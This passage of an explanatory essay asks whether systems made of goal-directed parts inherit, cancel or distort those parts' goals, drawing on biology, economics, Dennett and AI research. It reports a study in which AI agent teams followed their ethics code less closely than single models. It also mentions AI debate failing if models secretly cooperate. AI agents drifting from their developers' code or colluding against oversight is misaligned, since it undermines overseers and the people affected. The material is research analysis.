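# Whether systems built from goal-directed parts inherit, cancel or distort those parts' goals

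## Parts, wholes and what counts as a goal

Bodies are made of cells, firms are made of employees, and a growing number of AI systems are made of several models working together. An observer can often describe each part as pursuing a goal: a cell crawls towards a chemical, an employee works for a wage, and a model tries to finish the task in its instructions. The whole system can also look purposeful, but its purpose may differ from theirs.

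Many cells, for example, can sense a chemical and move towards or away from higher concentrations of it, a behaviour called chemotaxis. Malet-Engra, Yu and colleagues (2015), in *Collective cell motility promotes chemotactic prowess and resistance to chemorepulsion*, exposed cancerous white blood cells to CCL19, a signalling molecule that normally attracts them. Where the concentration rose steeply, single cells turned away from the source, but clusters kept moving towards it.

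A car plant in Fremont, California, changed in the same way. General Motors closed it in 1982, when its quality was the worst in the company and absenteeism regularly reached 20% or more. It reopened as NUMMI, a joint venture with Toyota that used Toyota's production system and kept the old union. The Lean Enterprise Institute reports that about 85% of the starting workers came from the old plant. Absenteeism fell to 2%, and within a year the plant's quality was GM's best, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Change a Culture*.

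With AI agents, the change can go in the opposite direction. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same business problems to a single AI model and to teams of agents running on that model, each with its own role. Anthropic had trained the model to follow a published code of conduct. The teams served the client's business goals better but followed the code less closely. Human raters, working blind, scored 74 of the resulting proposals for ethics. After the researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, the teams averaged 0.38 and the single model 0.72.

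For the cells, the plant and the AI team alike, the question is whether the whole pursues its parts' goals and, if not, what happened to those goals.

### A goal is what predicts behaviour

The question needs a definition of "goal" that fits a white blood cell, a factory and a piece of software equally well. The philosopher Daniel Dennett supplied one in *Intentional Systems* (1971), which considered how a person might predict the moves of a chess-playing computer. One could trace the electricity through the circuits (the physical stance), which would work in principle but take far too long. One could also read the program and assume that every component does its job (the design stance), but good chess machines had already grown too complex for that, even for their designers. An opponent instead assumes that the machine aims at checkmate, considers what information it has about the board,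 and works out the most rational move given that aim and the rules of chess. Dennett called this the intentional stance.

Dennett admitted that such predictions are precarious. The opponent may misjudge what information the machine has, the position may not have a single best move, and a flaw in the program can make the prediction wrong. But often no other method is practical. On this approach, a system's goal is the outcome we should assume it is pursuing in order to best predict what it does.

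Saying that a system has a goal does not imply that it has feelings. Dennett pointed out that we can call what we ascribe to a computer beliefs and desires, or "Intentional whatnots", without changing the calculation we use to predict its behaviour. So a biologist who says a cell has the goal of reaching a chemical source is making a claim about where the cell will go, not about whether it wishes to get there. *Collective intelligence* (McMillen and Levin, 2024) describes tissues and embryos as solving problems, but expressly makes no claim about first-person experience. It adds that the components of a living system can do their own work "without any inkling of the large-scale goals" it serves. Many biologists remain uneasy with this language. *Cognition all the way down* (Levin and Dennett, 2020) observes that biologists speak freely of what a protein or a cell does and what function it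 has, but do not think that this commits them to reasons or purposes.

Dennett (1981) later went further in *True Believers*, holding that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer in the fullest sense. One can reject this claim and still keep the definition of a goal, which requires only that the strategy predict the system's behaviour.

A more serious worry is that the definition is too easy to satisfy. Dennett raised it himself with the example of the lectern in his lecture room. Suppose the lectern believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and desires above all to remain there. A rational lectern would then stay put, and it does. If that is enough for having a goal, everything has goals and the word is useless. Dennett answered that attributing this belief and desire to the lectern adds no predictive power, since everyone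 already knew it would do nothing. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett puts the requirement in terms of unity. His example is an animal that seeks food in many different ways, in response to different sensory inputs. A physiologist would find nothing that these behaviours share with one another but not with behaviour unrelated to food. The goal of getting food unites them. A thermostat does poorly by this standard, because one simple mechanism already explains everything it does.

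Dennett argued against the suspicion that goals exist only for observers who can't work out the physics. He imagined Martians who could predict the stock market particle by particle, down to the finger movements of a broker dialling a telephone. They would still miss something, he argued, if they failed to see that countless other movements, by other people, could have placed the same order with the same effect on the market. He concluded that anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that its success or failure is an objective matter. Evidence can therefore refute the claim that a firm or a team of AI agents pursues some goal.

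Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group on systems composed of humans and AIs, told Filan in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* that he calls a system an agent when its description in the intentional stance is short and efficient. For example, "The cat is chasing the mouse" summarizes a great deal of physics. The definition isn't limited to one level, since a corporation, a department inside it and a person inside the department can all be described this way. A collective agent is a group that an observer predicts well by treating it as one agent with one goal. A subagent is a part that is itself usefully described as an agent.

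### Functions and by-products

People often say "goal" when they mean a function, which is the job a part has in some larger design. In Dennett's scheme, functions belong to the design stance. An engineer taking this stance predicts a circuit by assuming that each resistor and transistor does its job. A resistor can have a function without pursuing anything. Even when a part does pursue something, its goal can differ from its function. A purchasing clerk's function may be to find the firm cheap supplies, but assuming he wants a quiet afternoon predicts his choices much better. An organisation chart records functions, so it is poor evidence about goals.

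By-products are effects that a system produces regularly but does nothing to secure. A factory makes noise every working day, but if someone soundproofs the building, nobody inside tries to restore the noise. The practical way to tell a goal from a by-product is to block the usual route to an outcome and see whether the system finds another. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* gives two biological examples. A salamander regrows a lost limb from wherever along the limb the cut falls, and the growth stops when the limb is complete. Experimenters also made tadpoles with eyes, nostrils and jaws in the wrong places. Most still became largely normal frogs, with the organs moving along paths that they never take in ordinary development. A fixed sequence of movements would have produced a deformed frog, so there is good reason to count the normal face as a goal of the tissue. Formal tests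 for a collective goal are meant to be more exact, but blocking the usual route is a sound first test.

### Inherit, cancel, distort

Three agents share a vehicle on an open plain. Each pulls in some direction with equal strength, and the vehicle moves by the average of the pulls. If **u**₁, **u**₂ and **u**₃ are arrows of length one pointing the way each agent pulls, the velocity is

**v** = (**u**₁ + **u**₂ + **u**₃) / 3,

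in units of the vehicle's top speed. This formula is the system's aggregation rule, the procedure that turns the parts' preferences or actions into one result.

Suppose all three want to reach the same town. The arrows coincide, and the vehicle drives there at full speed. The whole *inherits* its parts' goal, meaning it pursues a goal that they hold.

Now suppose one agent always pulls due north and the other two pull 120 degrees to either side of north. The pulls sum to zero, so the vehicle stands still. If a push moves it a kilometre in any direction, it stays there, so an outside observer would see no destination. The goals *cancel*, meaning that the parts' differing goals leave little or no trace in what the whole does.

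Finally, suppose each agent has its own town, with the three towns 30 kilometres apart at the corners of a triangle. Each agent pulls towards its town wherever the vehicle is. The vehicle drives to the middle of the triangle and stops there, about 17 kilometres from each town. This time, if something pushes the vehicle away, it drives back. An observer who knew nothing of the agents could predict its movements very well by assuming that it seeks the point with the smallest total distance to the three towns. None of the agents has that goal. The whole *distorts* its parts' goals when it pursues something systematically different from them, which is sometimes, as here, a goal that no part holds.

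Where the vehicle ends up depends on both the agents' goals and the rule for steering it. If one agent steers, the vehicle reaches a town, so it inherits that agent's goal but not the other two agents' goals.

In biologists' models, clusters of cells move by something like this tug of war. Experiments on white blood cells ruled out the simpler explanation that clustered cells merely pool their readings and average out the errors. In these experiments, as *Emergent collective chemotaxis without single-cell gradient sensing* (2015) summarises them, clusters follow the signal in shallow gradients while single cells show no direction, and in steeper gradients clusters and single cells move in opposite directions. As Camley, Zimmermann and colleagues point out in *Collective Signal Processing in Cluster Chemotaxis* (2016), averaging many cells that head away from the source would give a cluster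 that also heads away from it.

Their own model concerns neural crest cells, which migrate through the embryo and help to form the face. An isolated cell in the model wanders at random and ignores the signal. Cells that touch push away from each other, so those on the rim of a cluster pull outwards. In the simplest version the strength of each pull is proportional to the local concentration of the signal, *S*. For two cells on opposite sides of the cluster, the net pull is then

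*k*(*S*_front − *S*_back),

where *k* is a constant and the front is the side nearer the source. The front cell wins and the cluster climbs towards the source, although each cell is only getting away from its neighbours. The real cells fit this picture reasonably well. *Collective Chemotaxis Requires Contact-Dependent Cell Polarity* reports that they follow the signal more efficiently in a group than alone, partly because neighbours drag along any cell that has stalled.

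"Distort" is therefore not a criticism, because the distortion here is useful to the embryo. Distortion can also happen inside a single cell. McMillen and Levin note that in an electric field, crawling cells called keratocytes move towards the negative electrode, while fragments of the same cells move towards the positive one.

### The AI vocabulary

A language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict text. Developers then train it further, in Filan's summary, to try to be helpful, say true things and be nice. By itself, the model only produces more text. A scaffold is ordinary software that links model calls, tools and memory into one system, for example by running code the model has written and feeding back the result. A model that works towards a task within a scaffold is an AI agent. Shen and colleagues use "agent" to mean a single language model that a prompt has given a role.

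In their example of a software team, one agent acts as project manager, reads a document describing the product and splits the work into tickets. Coding agents take the tickets, write their portions in a shared body of code and ask one another for approval. In AI engineering, "subagent" usually means an agent like these coders, to which another agent has given part of a task. The whole team is an AI organization, meaning several agents with different roles that communicate and work towards a common goal. The term excludes systems in which agents compete with one another.

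A system is aligned when it behaves as the people responsible for it intend. Researchers measure this in different ways. For business proposals, Shen and colleagues had a language model grade the text on eight criteria adapted from Anthropic's code, such as anti-discrimination and personal freedoms. For software, they measured the share of misinformation among the articles a news recommender picked and the share of sepsis cases a hospital treatment policy missed. They say they are not measuring ethics in any broader sense.

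### From parts to whole and back

Most mistakes in this subject come from two inferences. The fallacy of composition is to assume that the whole must share a property of its parts, for example that a group must be good because every member is. The fallacy of division is the reverse, such as assuming that the members must be bad because the group is. Some properties do carry over, so a machine built entirely of steel parts is a steel machine, but a machine built entirely of light parts can still be heavy. Whether good conduct carries over has to be determined case by case.

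Shen and colleagues present the composition version as a natural expectation that agents trained to follow guidelines would reinforce one another through discussion and review. That expectation failed with Claude Opus 4.1, but results varied with other models. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics penalty for working as a team shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 in the consultancy tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1, and almost vanished in the sepsis task. It stayed at 0.142 in the news task, even though the newer model behaved better both alone and in a team. OpenAI's models showed a gap in only some scenarios. Better parts therefore sometimes make a better whole, but nobody could have predicted from the parts alone in which tasks this would happen.

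Toyota faced the division version, which infers bad workers from a bad plant, at Fremont. Its managers wondered how workers with such a bad reputation could support a system that relied on them to build in quality. MIT Sloan Management Review credits the turnaround to the new system, with "the exact same" workers. That overstates it a little, since some of the workforce was new and the returning workers had chosen to apply. Still, the theory that bad workers had made a bad plant could hold only if a very small number of workers had caused the problems and all of them happened to stay away.

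The same mistake is easy to make with software. In one of the consultancy tasks, the client wanted to grow a social media business. The teams' proposals, excluding cases where the model refused, scored 3.41 out of 7 for ethics. The same model scored 6.53 when it worked alone on the same request. Anyone who read only the teams' proposals might well blame the model for their low score.

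## How to test whether a group has a goal of its own

A rough test for a goal is to block the usual route to an outcome and see whether the system finds another. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) developed an exact test for groups. They are concerned that several simple AI systems might together form a collective agent with goals that none of them has. Like Dennett, they attribute goals to a group when doing so helps predict its behaviour.

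### Matching a detailed model to a coarse one

The test compares two models of the same system. The detailed model describes what each member observes, does and wants. The coarse model replaces some or all of the members with a single decision-maker with one goal.

Two translation rules connect the detailed model to the coarse one. The first, τ, translates outcomes, for example by turning many people's actions into one national total. The second, ω, translates interventions, which are changes an experimenter makes to how part of the system works. For example, a tax on a thousand citizens in the detailed model might become one change to their country's preferences in the coarse model.

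The coarse model passes if, for every intervention *y* that the dictionary covers,

P_detailed(τ(outcome), after *y*) = P_coarse(outcome, after ω(*y*)).

If we intervene in the detailed model and translate the result, we must get the same outcomes, with the same probabilities, as when we translate the intervention and apply it to the coarse model. Doing nothing counts as an intervention, so the models' ordinary behaviour must also match.

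A group's ordinary behaviour can fit a goal without showing that the group has that goal. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. It gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock does what something trying to stop the water would do, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit, however, would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

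Members who share a goal can still fail the test as a group. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1. Both receive 2 points if they both choose 1, 1 point if they both choose 0, and nothing if they differ. If each makes its best choice given what the other is doing, they can get stuck at 0, because either one would lose its point by switching alone. The coarse model treats the pair as a single agent, which would always take the 2 points, so it misses an outcome that the detailed model allows. Jørgensen and colleagues show that the pair passes if each agent instead makes its choice correctly expecting the other to respond with its own best choice. So whether a group acts as one agent depends on both what its members want and how they reason about one another.

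### The actor and the critic

Many programs that learn from rewards use a two-part design called actor-critic. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and aims only to make its prediction errors small. The actor chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. Neither part aims at the reward itself, but the pair seems to pursue it. Kenton and colleagues drew a diagram of the pair as a single agent, without showing that this simplification was legitimate. Jørgensen and colleagues proved that it was for a simple case.

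In their example there are two actions and two states of the world, each numbered 0 and 1. Action *a* leads to state 1 with probability *s*ₐ, and otherwise to state 0. The reward is either 1 or nothing, and the chance of receiving it is *r*₀ in state 0 and *r*₁ in state 1. The expected reward from action *a* is therefore

*q*ₐ = (1 − *s*ₐ)*r*₀ + *s*ₐ*r*₁.

A critic that minimises its squared error will predict exactly the expected reward of each action, and the actor will take the action with the higher prediction. The coarse model has no critic, only a single agent whose goal is the reward. This agent works out the expected reward of each action and takes the better one. Because it compares the same two numbers as the actor, it always makes the same choice.

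For example, suppose action 0 has a 20% chance of leading to state 1 and action 1 has a 70% chance. The chance of reward is 10% in state 0 and 90% in state 1. The critic predicts 0.26 for action 0 and 0.66 for action 1, and the actor takes action 1. If an experimenter swaps the two states' rewards, the predictions become 0.74 and 0.34, and the actor switches to action 0. A reward-maximiser would do the same, so the pair pursues a goal that neither part holds.

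Checking a system part by part can miss an incentive that only the whole system has. One method of safety analysis infers an agent's incentives from a diagram of what influences what. Applied to the actor and the critic separately, it suggests that neither has an incentive to manipulate the state of the world. But the pair does have one, because the state determines the reward.

The proof assumes a critic that predicts perfectly, which real critics only approximate. The dictionary also has no entry for the critic, so the match doesn't cover interventions on it. For example, we would need the two-part model to predict that if someone fixed the critic's predictions at false values, the actor would follow them and the pair would stop pursuing the reward.

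### Parts that never adapt

The same framework can sometimes rule out a group agent. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that if each member follows a fixed rule, which no change elsewhere in the system can alter, then a decision-maker composed of those members cannot be a "non-trivial" agent, meaning one that follows different rules in at least two sets of circumstances. A member with a fixed rule may still react to what it observes, as a thermostat reacts to temperature.

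The proposition has two other conditions. Every setting of the coarse model must correspond to some intervention in the detailed one, and the dictionary must not merge different things that the decision-maker can observe. The proof starts with any two settings of the coarse model and the interventions that produce them in the detailed one. The members follow the same rules under both interventions. Since the models match, the coarse decision-maker must also follow the same rule in both settings, so it isn't adapting to anything.

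The dictionary must not lump observations together. Suppose guards admit visitors with blue badges and turn away visitors with green ones, but a coarse model records only whether a visitor has a badge. If a larger share of visitors arrive with blue badges, the guards will seem to have grown more lenient, even though their rules haven't changed.

Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results like this could help with AI debate, a safety method in which models argue against each other and which fails if they secretly cooperate. For now the result is too narrow to be very reassuring, since people usually want AI agents that do adapt to circumstances. Where we draw the boundary of the system also matters. Kenton and colleagues point out that a program generally won't adapt after its training ends, but that the program and its training process together will, because training in a different world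 would have produced a different program. The proposition might therefore rule out a group goal for a set of frozen programs but not for the larger system that retrains them every week.

### Five countries and a thousand citizens

Outside small examples an exact match is a lot to ask, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how close a coarse model can come. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, where each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility, the number that he or she tries to make as large as possible, is

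*U* = *aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²,

where *q* is the country's own pollution and *Q* is the world total. The numbers *a*, *b* and *d* differ from citizen to citizen. The interventions lowered citizens' *a*, their taste for pollution, as a tax or a campaign might.

In the detailed model, every citizen of every country is a player, and the result is a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. In the coarse model, the players are the five countries, each with a utility function of the same form. The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' preferences, and tested it on 500 more. As a baseline, they predicted that the interventions would leave pollution unchanged.

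They tried three voting rules. Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) voting, citizens report their preferences, payments encourage honest reports, and the country chooses the level that maximises the sum of its citizens' utilities. Under median voting, it adopts the middle vote. Under a random dictator, it adopts the preferences of one citizen chosen by lot. The errors below are average errors in predicted pollution, summed over the five countries.

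| Voting rule | Reduction in error | Error, baseline | Error, countries as agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 95.0% | 1.254 | 0.062 |
| Median | 88.6% | 1.248 | 0.142 |
| Random dictator | −9.3% | 4.645 | 5.077 |

The VCG result is the least surprising because adding utility functions of this form gives another of the same form. Each country is therefore exactly an agent in this case, and the remaining error comes from estimating the translation. The median result is more informative because nothing guaranteed it.

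Under the random dictator rule, the country acts like an agent with the goal of whichever citizen is drawn. But the next draw picks a different citizen, so no single goal predicts the country's behaviour across draws. The citizens are the same under all three rules, so the voting rule alone determines whether a country has a stable goal. There are separate theorems about which goals voting can produce.

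The researchers present the simulation as a proof of concept and chose simplicity over realism. They also gave citizens and countries the same form of utility function, which made it easier for the coarse model to work.

### What couples buy

Economists had already run a similar test on real households. The textbook consumer is a person who gets the most utility possible from a budget, and economists have often treated a whole household as one such consumer. This assumption has testable consequences.

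Suppose the price of wine rises by a dollar a bottle, and a household given just enough extra money to make up for it goes to the cinema twice more a month. If the household is a single maximiser, a similarly compensated one-dollar rise in the price of a cinema ticket must lead it to buy two more bottles of wine a month. Economists call this Slutsky symmetry. If *S*ᵢⱼ is the effect of good *j*'s price on purchases of good *i*, after compensation, then *S*ᵢⱼ = *S*ⱼᵢ for every pair of goods. Strictly, this holds for very small price changes. A single maximiser should also pool its income, so that what it buys depends on the total and not on who earned it.

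Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, worked out what to expect if a household instead contains two people with different goals. They assumed only that the couple is efficient, meaning that it never passes up a change that would help one partner without hurting the other. The price effects then no longer need to be symmetric, but they must take the form

*S*ᵢⱼ = *M*ᵢⱼ + *u*ᵢ*v*ⱼ,

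where *M* is symmetric. The extra term has a natural interpretation. A change in the price of good *j* can shift the balance of power between the partners by some amount *v*ⱼ, and a shift in power changes how much of good *i* they buy by *u*ᵢ. Since one number describes the balance between two people, one such term is enough. A household of *k* people may need *k* − 1 of them.

Browning and Chiappori tested these conditions on Canadian surveys of household spending. Single people passed the symmetry test, but couples failed both that test and the test of income pooling. No test on the couples' data rejected the weaker conditions for two efficient bargainers.

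The single people are an important control, because we would expect them to fail too if bad data or a poor statistical model had caused the couples' failure. The couples' success on the looser condition is weaker evidence, because that condition is easier to satisfy. Two people can also share a budget in other ways. Lechene and Preston (2000) derived how far from symmetry a couple's purchases should be if the partners do not bargain and each simply responds to what the other buys. Still, the data count against treating a couple as one agent with one fixed goal. They are consistent with a couple that wastes nothing but whose joint goal changes with the balance of power between the partners.

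### Wholes and parts of the same kind

In the household model, the partners have goals but the household has only a pattern of purchases, so the model describes its two levels with different kinds of object. In *Hierarchical Agency*, a dialogue with the AI model Claude, Kulveit argues that AI safety lacks a good mathematical theory of agents made up of other agents. His first requirement is that such a theory use the same type of object at every level. A theory in which agents vote and produce a "contract" fails this requirement, because a contract is not an agent and cannot be a member of something larger.

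Kulveit also wants the theory to be rich enough to describe real situations, such as a conflict between levels or a whole that gains agency at its parts' expense. A company, for example, might have the goal of making its employees more loyal. Finally, he wants the theory's objects to represent something like beliefs and goals. He thinks an existing theory, Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian Frames, goes roughly in this direction but suits actions better than goals. His model for success is game theory, which found a common mathematical structure in subjects as different as warfare and board games.

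The work of Jørgensen and colleagues partly achieves this. Their coarse model is the same kind of object as their detailed one, and agents have goals in both, so a country made up of citizens could itself be a member of an alliance. But their models describe a system after its members have settled into an equilibrium, and don't naturally describe how the members learn or how a whole gradually gains control over its parts. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) offers another partial answer, in which agents combine by pooling their probabilities.

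Some readers doubt that one theory can cover every scale. One commenter on Kulveit's dialogue warned that in physics the rules can change between small and large scales. Another suggested treating agency as a matter of degree, since mobs, companies and countries are all somewhat less agent-like than people.

### Goals that fit anything

An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes has no reason to prefer any action, so whatever it does counts as a best choice. In this mathematics, it is the exact counterpart of Dennett's lectern, which "wants" to stay where it is. Jørgensen and colleagues accept that everything in their models is an agent in this empty sense. Describing something this way never produces a false prediction, because it doesn't predict what the thing will do.

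Requiring an agent to be non-trivial excludes the rock in the pipe, which never adapts, but not a system that changes its behaviour arbitrarily whenever circumstances change. Such a system's behaviour is compatible with total indifference, so it still passes as a non-trivial agent. Anyone who says that a group has a goal should therefore name a goal that rules out some behaviour. The country simulation met this standard by fixing the form of the countries' utility functions in advance, and the countries under random dictators did not fit that form.

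A reviewer of Kulveit's dialogue sketched a stricter rule, under which we may attribute a goal to a decision only if, given suitable beliefs, the goal makes that decision the single best one available. A goal that ranks another option equally high doesn't count. In the reviewer's example, two players can each choose heads, choose tails or flip a coin. If both flip, each may have a good reason, as in a game where an opponent would exploit any predictable choice. But no goal for the pair makes two coin flips the single best option, because flipping scores the average of the four possible results, and the pair could do at least as well by choosing the best of them. Under this rule, we could therefore attribute a goal to each player but not to the pair.

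*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether by watching behaviour or by looking for goals inside a model. Behaviour rarely singles out one goal, since many utility functions can lead to the same choices, but it can still refute a particular claim about goals. The Canadian couples might have had any number of goals, and the surveys still counted against every theory that gave each couple a single fixed one.

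### Whether subagents add any predictions

The opposite worry is that describing a system as a set of subagents isn't useful. One commenter on Kulveit's dialogue granted that we can model a human mind as several agents, but objected that "it's not doing much useful work". The commenter expected such a model to be no more useful for the first human-level AI systems, which would have separate components that we would not predict well by treating them as agents.

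Modelling a couple as two agents is useful because the model allows only one particular form of departure from symmetry, and the data fitted that form. We also need to treat the actor and the critic as two parts to predict what happens when someone tampers with the critic. Neither case shows that a single mind divides up in the same way. Anyone who claims that it does needs a comparable result, in which a model with several agents correctly predicts something that a model with one agent gets wrong.

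A related test is whether a group contains information that none of its members has alone. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) gave groups of ten AI agents a guessing game. Each agent named a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all reacted the same way, the total would swing back and forth past the target.

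One of Riedl's measures starts with how much the group's current error reveals about its next error. It then subtracts what each member's guess reveals about that next error, added up over all the members. A positive result means that the group's total predicts its own future better than the separate guesses do. (The measure can miss real cases, because it subtracts the same information several times when members duplicate one another.)

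Across Riedl's measures, groups given only basic instructions showed strong joint patterns over time but little coordination between agents. When each agent had a persona and an instruction to think about what the others might do, the agents took on stable, complementary roles directed at the target. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) discusses these experiments and notes that performance improved only when the agents were both differentiated and integrated. As the groups with basic instructions illustrate, a group can have structure that its members lack separately without pursuing anything in particular, so a positive score on such a measure is not by itself evidence of a goal.

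## Adding up and voting on the members' preferences

In the pollution simulation, whether a country had a stable goal depended on its voting rule. Economists and philosophers have proved more general results about what any rule can produce from members' preferences. They usually start with the easiest case, in which members report their preferences honestly and those preferences stay fixed. Even then, a group can end up with a goal that none of its members has, or with preferences too incoherent to count as a goal.

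### Why the group's utility must be a sum

The most encouraging result comes from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. It has two premises. The first is that each member, and also the group, follows expected utility theory. This means that we can give every outcome a number, its utility, so that the member or group always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. The second is a Pareto condition, which says that if every member is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group. It follows, in the compact statement of Mongin (1994), that

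*u* = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ + *b*,

where *u* is the group's utility, *u*₁ to *u*ₙ are the members' utilities, and the other letters are constants. The group must therefore maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

*Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) explains why with an example involving two people and some fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so for each of them a banana has utility 1 and a coconut 0. Ann's utility for an apple is *a*, which means she is indifferent between an apple and a gamble that gives her a banana with probability *a* and otherwise a coconut. Bob's utility for a strawberry is *s*. On the group's scale, a banana for both has utility 1 and a coconut for both has utility 0. The task is to find the group's utility for giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

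A coin flip can decide which fruit Ann and Bob get in two ways. In the first, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob the strawberry. Either way, Ann has an even chance of the apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of the strawberry or a coconut. Both are indifferent between the two flips, so the group must be too. Since two coconuts have utility 0, the group's utility for the apple and strawberry together must equal its utility for the apple with a coconut plus its utility for the strawberry with a coconut.

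Let *w* be the group's utility for giving Ann a banana and Bob a coconut. Ann is indifferent between an apple and a banana with probability *a*, and Bob gets a coconut in either case, so the group's utility for Ann's apple with Bob's coconut is *aw*. If *v* is the group's utility for giving Bob the banana and Ann the coconut, the same reasoning gives *sv* for Bob's strawberry. The total is *aw* + *sv*, a weighted sum of *a* and *s*.

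Harsanyi's proof contained a mistake, as *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes, but later authors gave correct proofs. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that Harsanyi's conclusion holds approximately when the premises nearly hold.

A group that maximises such a sum can choose an option that no member likes best. Suppose Ann and Bob count equally and are choosing a holiday. Ann's utilities for the beach, the lake and the mountains are 10, 7 and 0, and Bob's are 0, 7 and 10. The totals are 10, 14 and 10, so they go to the lake. This distortion is mild, because as long as every weight is positive, the group never chooses an option when all its members prefer the same alternative.

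The theorem doesn't determine the weights. The Pareto condition above even allows a weight to be zero or negative. If the group meets a stronger condition and prefers any option that is better for someone and worse for nobody, all the weights are positive, but someone still has to decide how much each member counts.

Critics have also attacked the first premise. Suppose Ann and Bob value a single prize equally and have equal weights. Tossing a coin for the prize then scores no higher in the sum than giving it to Ann, although many people would call the coin toss fairer. A group that cares about this kind of fairness doesn't follow expected utility theory, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

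### Members who disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's members may want different things, but they agree on the odds of every gamble. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, show what can go wrong when they don't. Two gentlemen have agreed to fight a duel to the death, and either can back out. Each assigns utility 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to losing. If each is 85% sure that he will win, he expects

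0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1

from the duel, and prefers to fight. Since both prefer the duel, the usual Pareto condition requires the group to prefer it too. But whoever wins, the two utilities add up to −4, compared with 0 if they stay at home. If the men count equally, no belief about who will win could make the sum favour the duel.

Mongin (2016) calls this "spurious unanimity". The men agree on what to do only because their disagreements about values and facts offset each other. More generally, suppose the members of a group differ in both their utilities and their probabilities, and the group must have one utility function and one set of probabilities. Then, according to Mongin, even fairly weak Pareto conditions lead to dictatorship, and a strong one is impossible to satisfy.

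Gilboa and colleagues respond by weakening the Pareto condition so that it covers only gambles whose odds all the members agree on. They prove that the group's utility is then a weighted sum of its members' utilities, and its probabilities are a weighted sum of its members' probabilities. The weaker condition doesn't imply that the group should want a duel when the gentlemen agree to fight, because they disagree about the odds.

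Even the weaker condition can mislead when members have private information. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) discusses this problem using bets on a horse race. Suppose that, in a race of three horses, one member knows that horse 1 can't win, another knows that horse 2 can't, and each gives the remaining two horses even odds. Both are indifferent between betting on horse 3 and betting against it, so the condition requires the group to be indifferent too. If they shared their information, they would know that horse 3 was certain to win. Averaging their probabilities gives horse 3 only a 50% chance, whereas multiplying them (logarithmic pooling) correctly gives 100%.

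Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, keeps the full Pareto condition and gives up the single set of group beliefs instead. He imagines two players, such as two nations or a couple buying a household robot, who want one machine to act for both of them. They know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Critch asks what the machine must do if no other policy is to look better to both players. He proves that it must judge each player's interests using that player's own beliefs, and that it must gradually favour the player whose beliefs better predict what it observes. After an observation *o*, player *j*'s weight is proportional to

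*w*ⱼ × *P*ⱼ(*o*),

where *w*ⱼ is the player's starting weight and *P*ⱼ(*o*) is the probability that the player gave to that observation, given the machine's actions.

Suppose Ann and Bob start with equal weights, and Ann thinks there is a 90% chance of rain tomorrow while Bob thinks there is a 10% chance. If it rains, Ann's weight rises to 0.9 and Bob's falls to 0.1. If it stays dry, those weights are reversed. Both accept this arrangement in advance because each expects to end up with more weight. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) describes such contracts as implicitly settling bets between the parties. A machine built this way for the two gentlemen would hold the duel. It would also be hard to describe as an agent with one fixed goal. As with the Canadian couples, its joint goal changes with the balance of power, which here depends on whose predictions have come true.

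When the players share the same beliefs, every observation multiplies their weights by the same factor. Their relative weights therefore stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's sum, and the group has a stable joint goal. But few groups share the same beliefs. People who all want peace and prosperity disagree about how to achieve them, and shareholders disagree about their firm's prospects.

A group that suspends judgment, holding a range of probabilities instead of picking one, still has trouble respecting all its members' preferences. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) adds to the Pareto condition the requirement that a group never rank one option at least as high as another unless some member does. It finds that under both conditions a group can respect all its members' preferences only if the members share a single set of probabilities. *When is it (im)possible to respect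 all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) also concludes that the Pareto condition is difficult to satisfy without ignoring someone, even when the group's preferences are allowed to be more flexible.

### Majorities that go round in circles

Most groups never measure utilities. They vote. Suppose three members rank three options as follows:

| Member | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
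| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Members 1 and 3 prefer A to B, members 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and members 2 and 3 prefer C to A. The group's preferences therefore form a cycle, although we would expect a group that prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this cycle in 1785.

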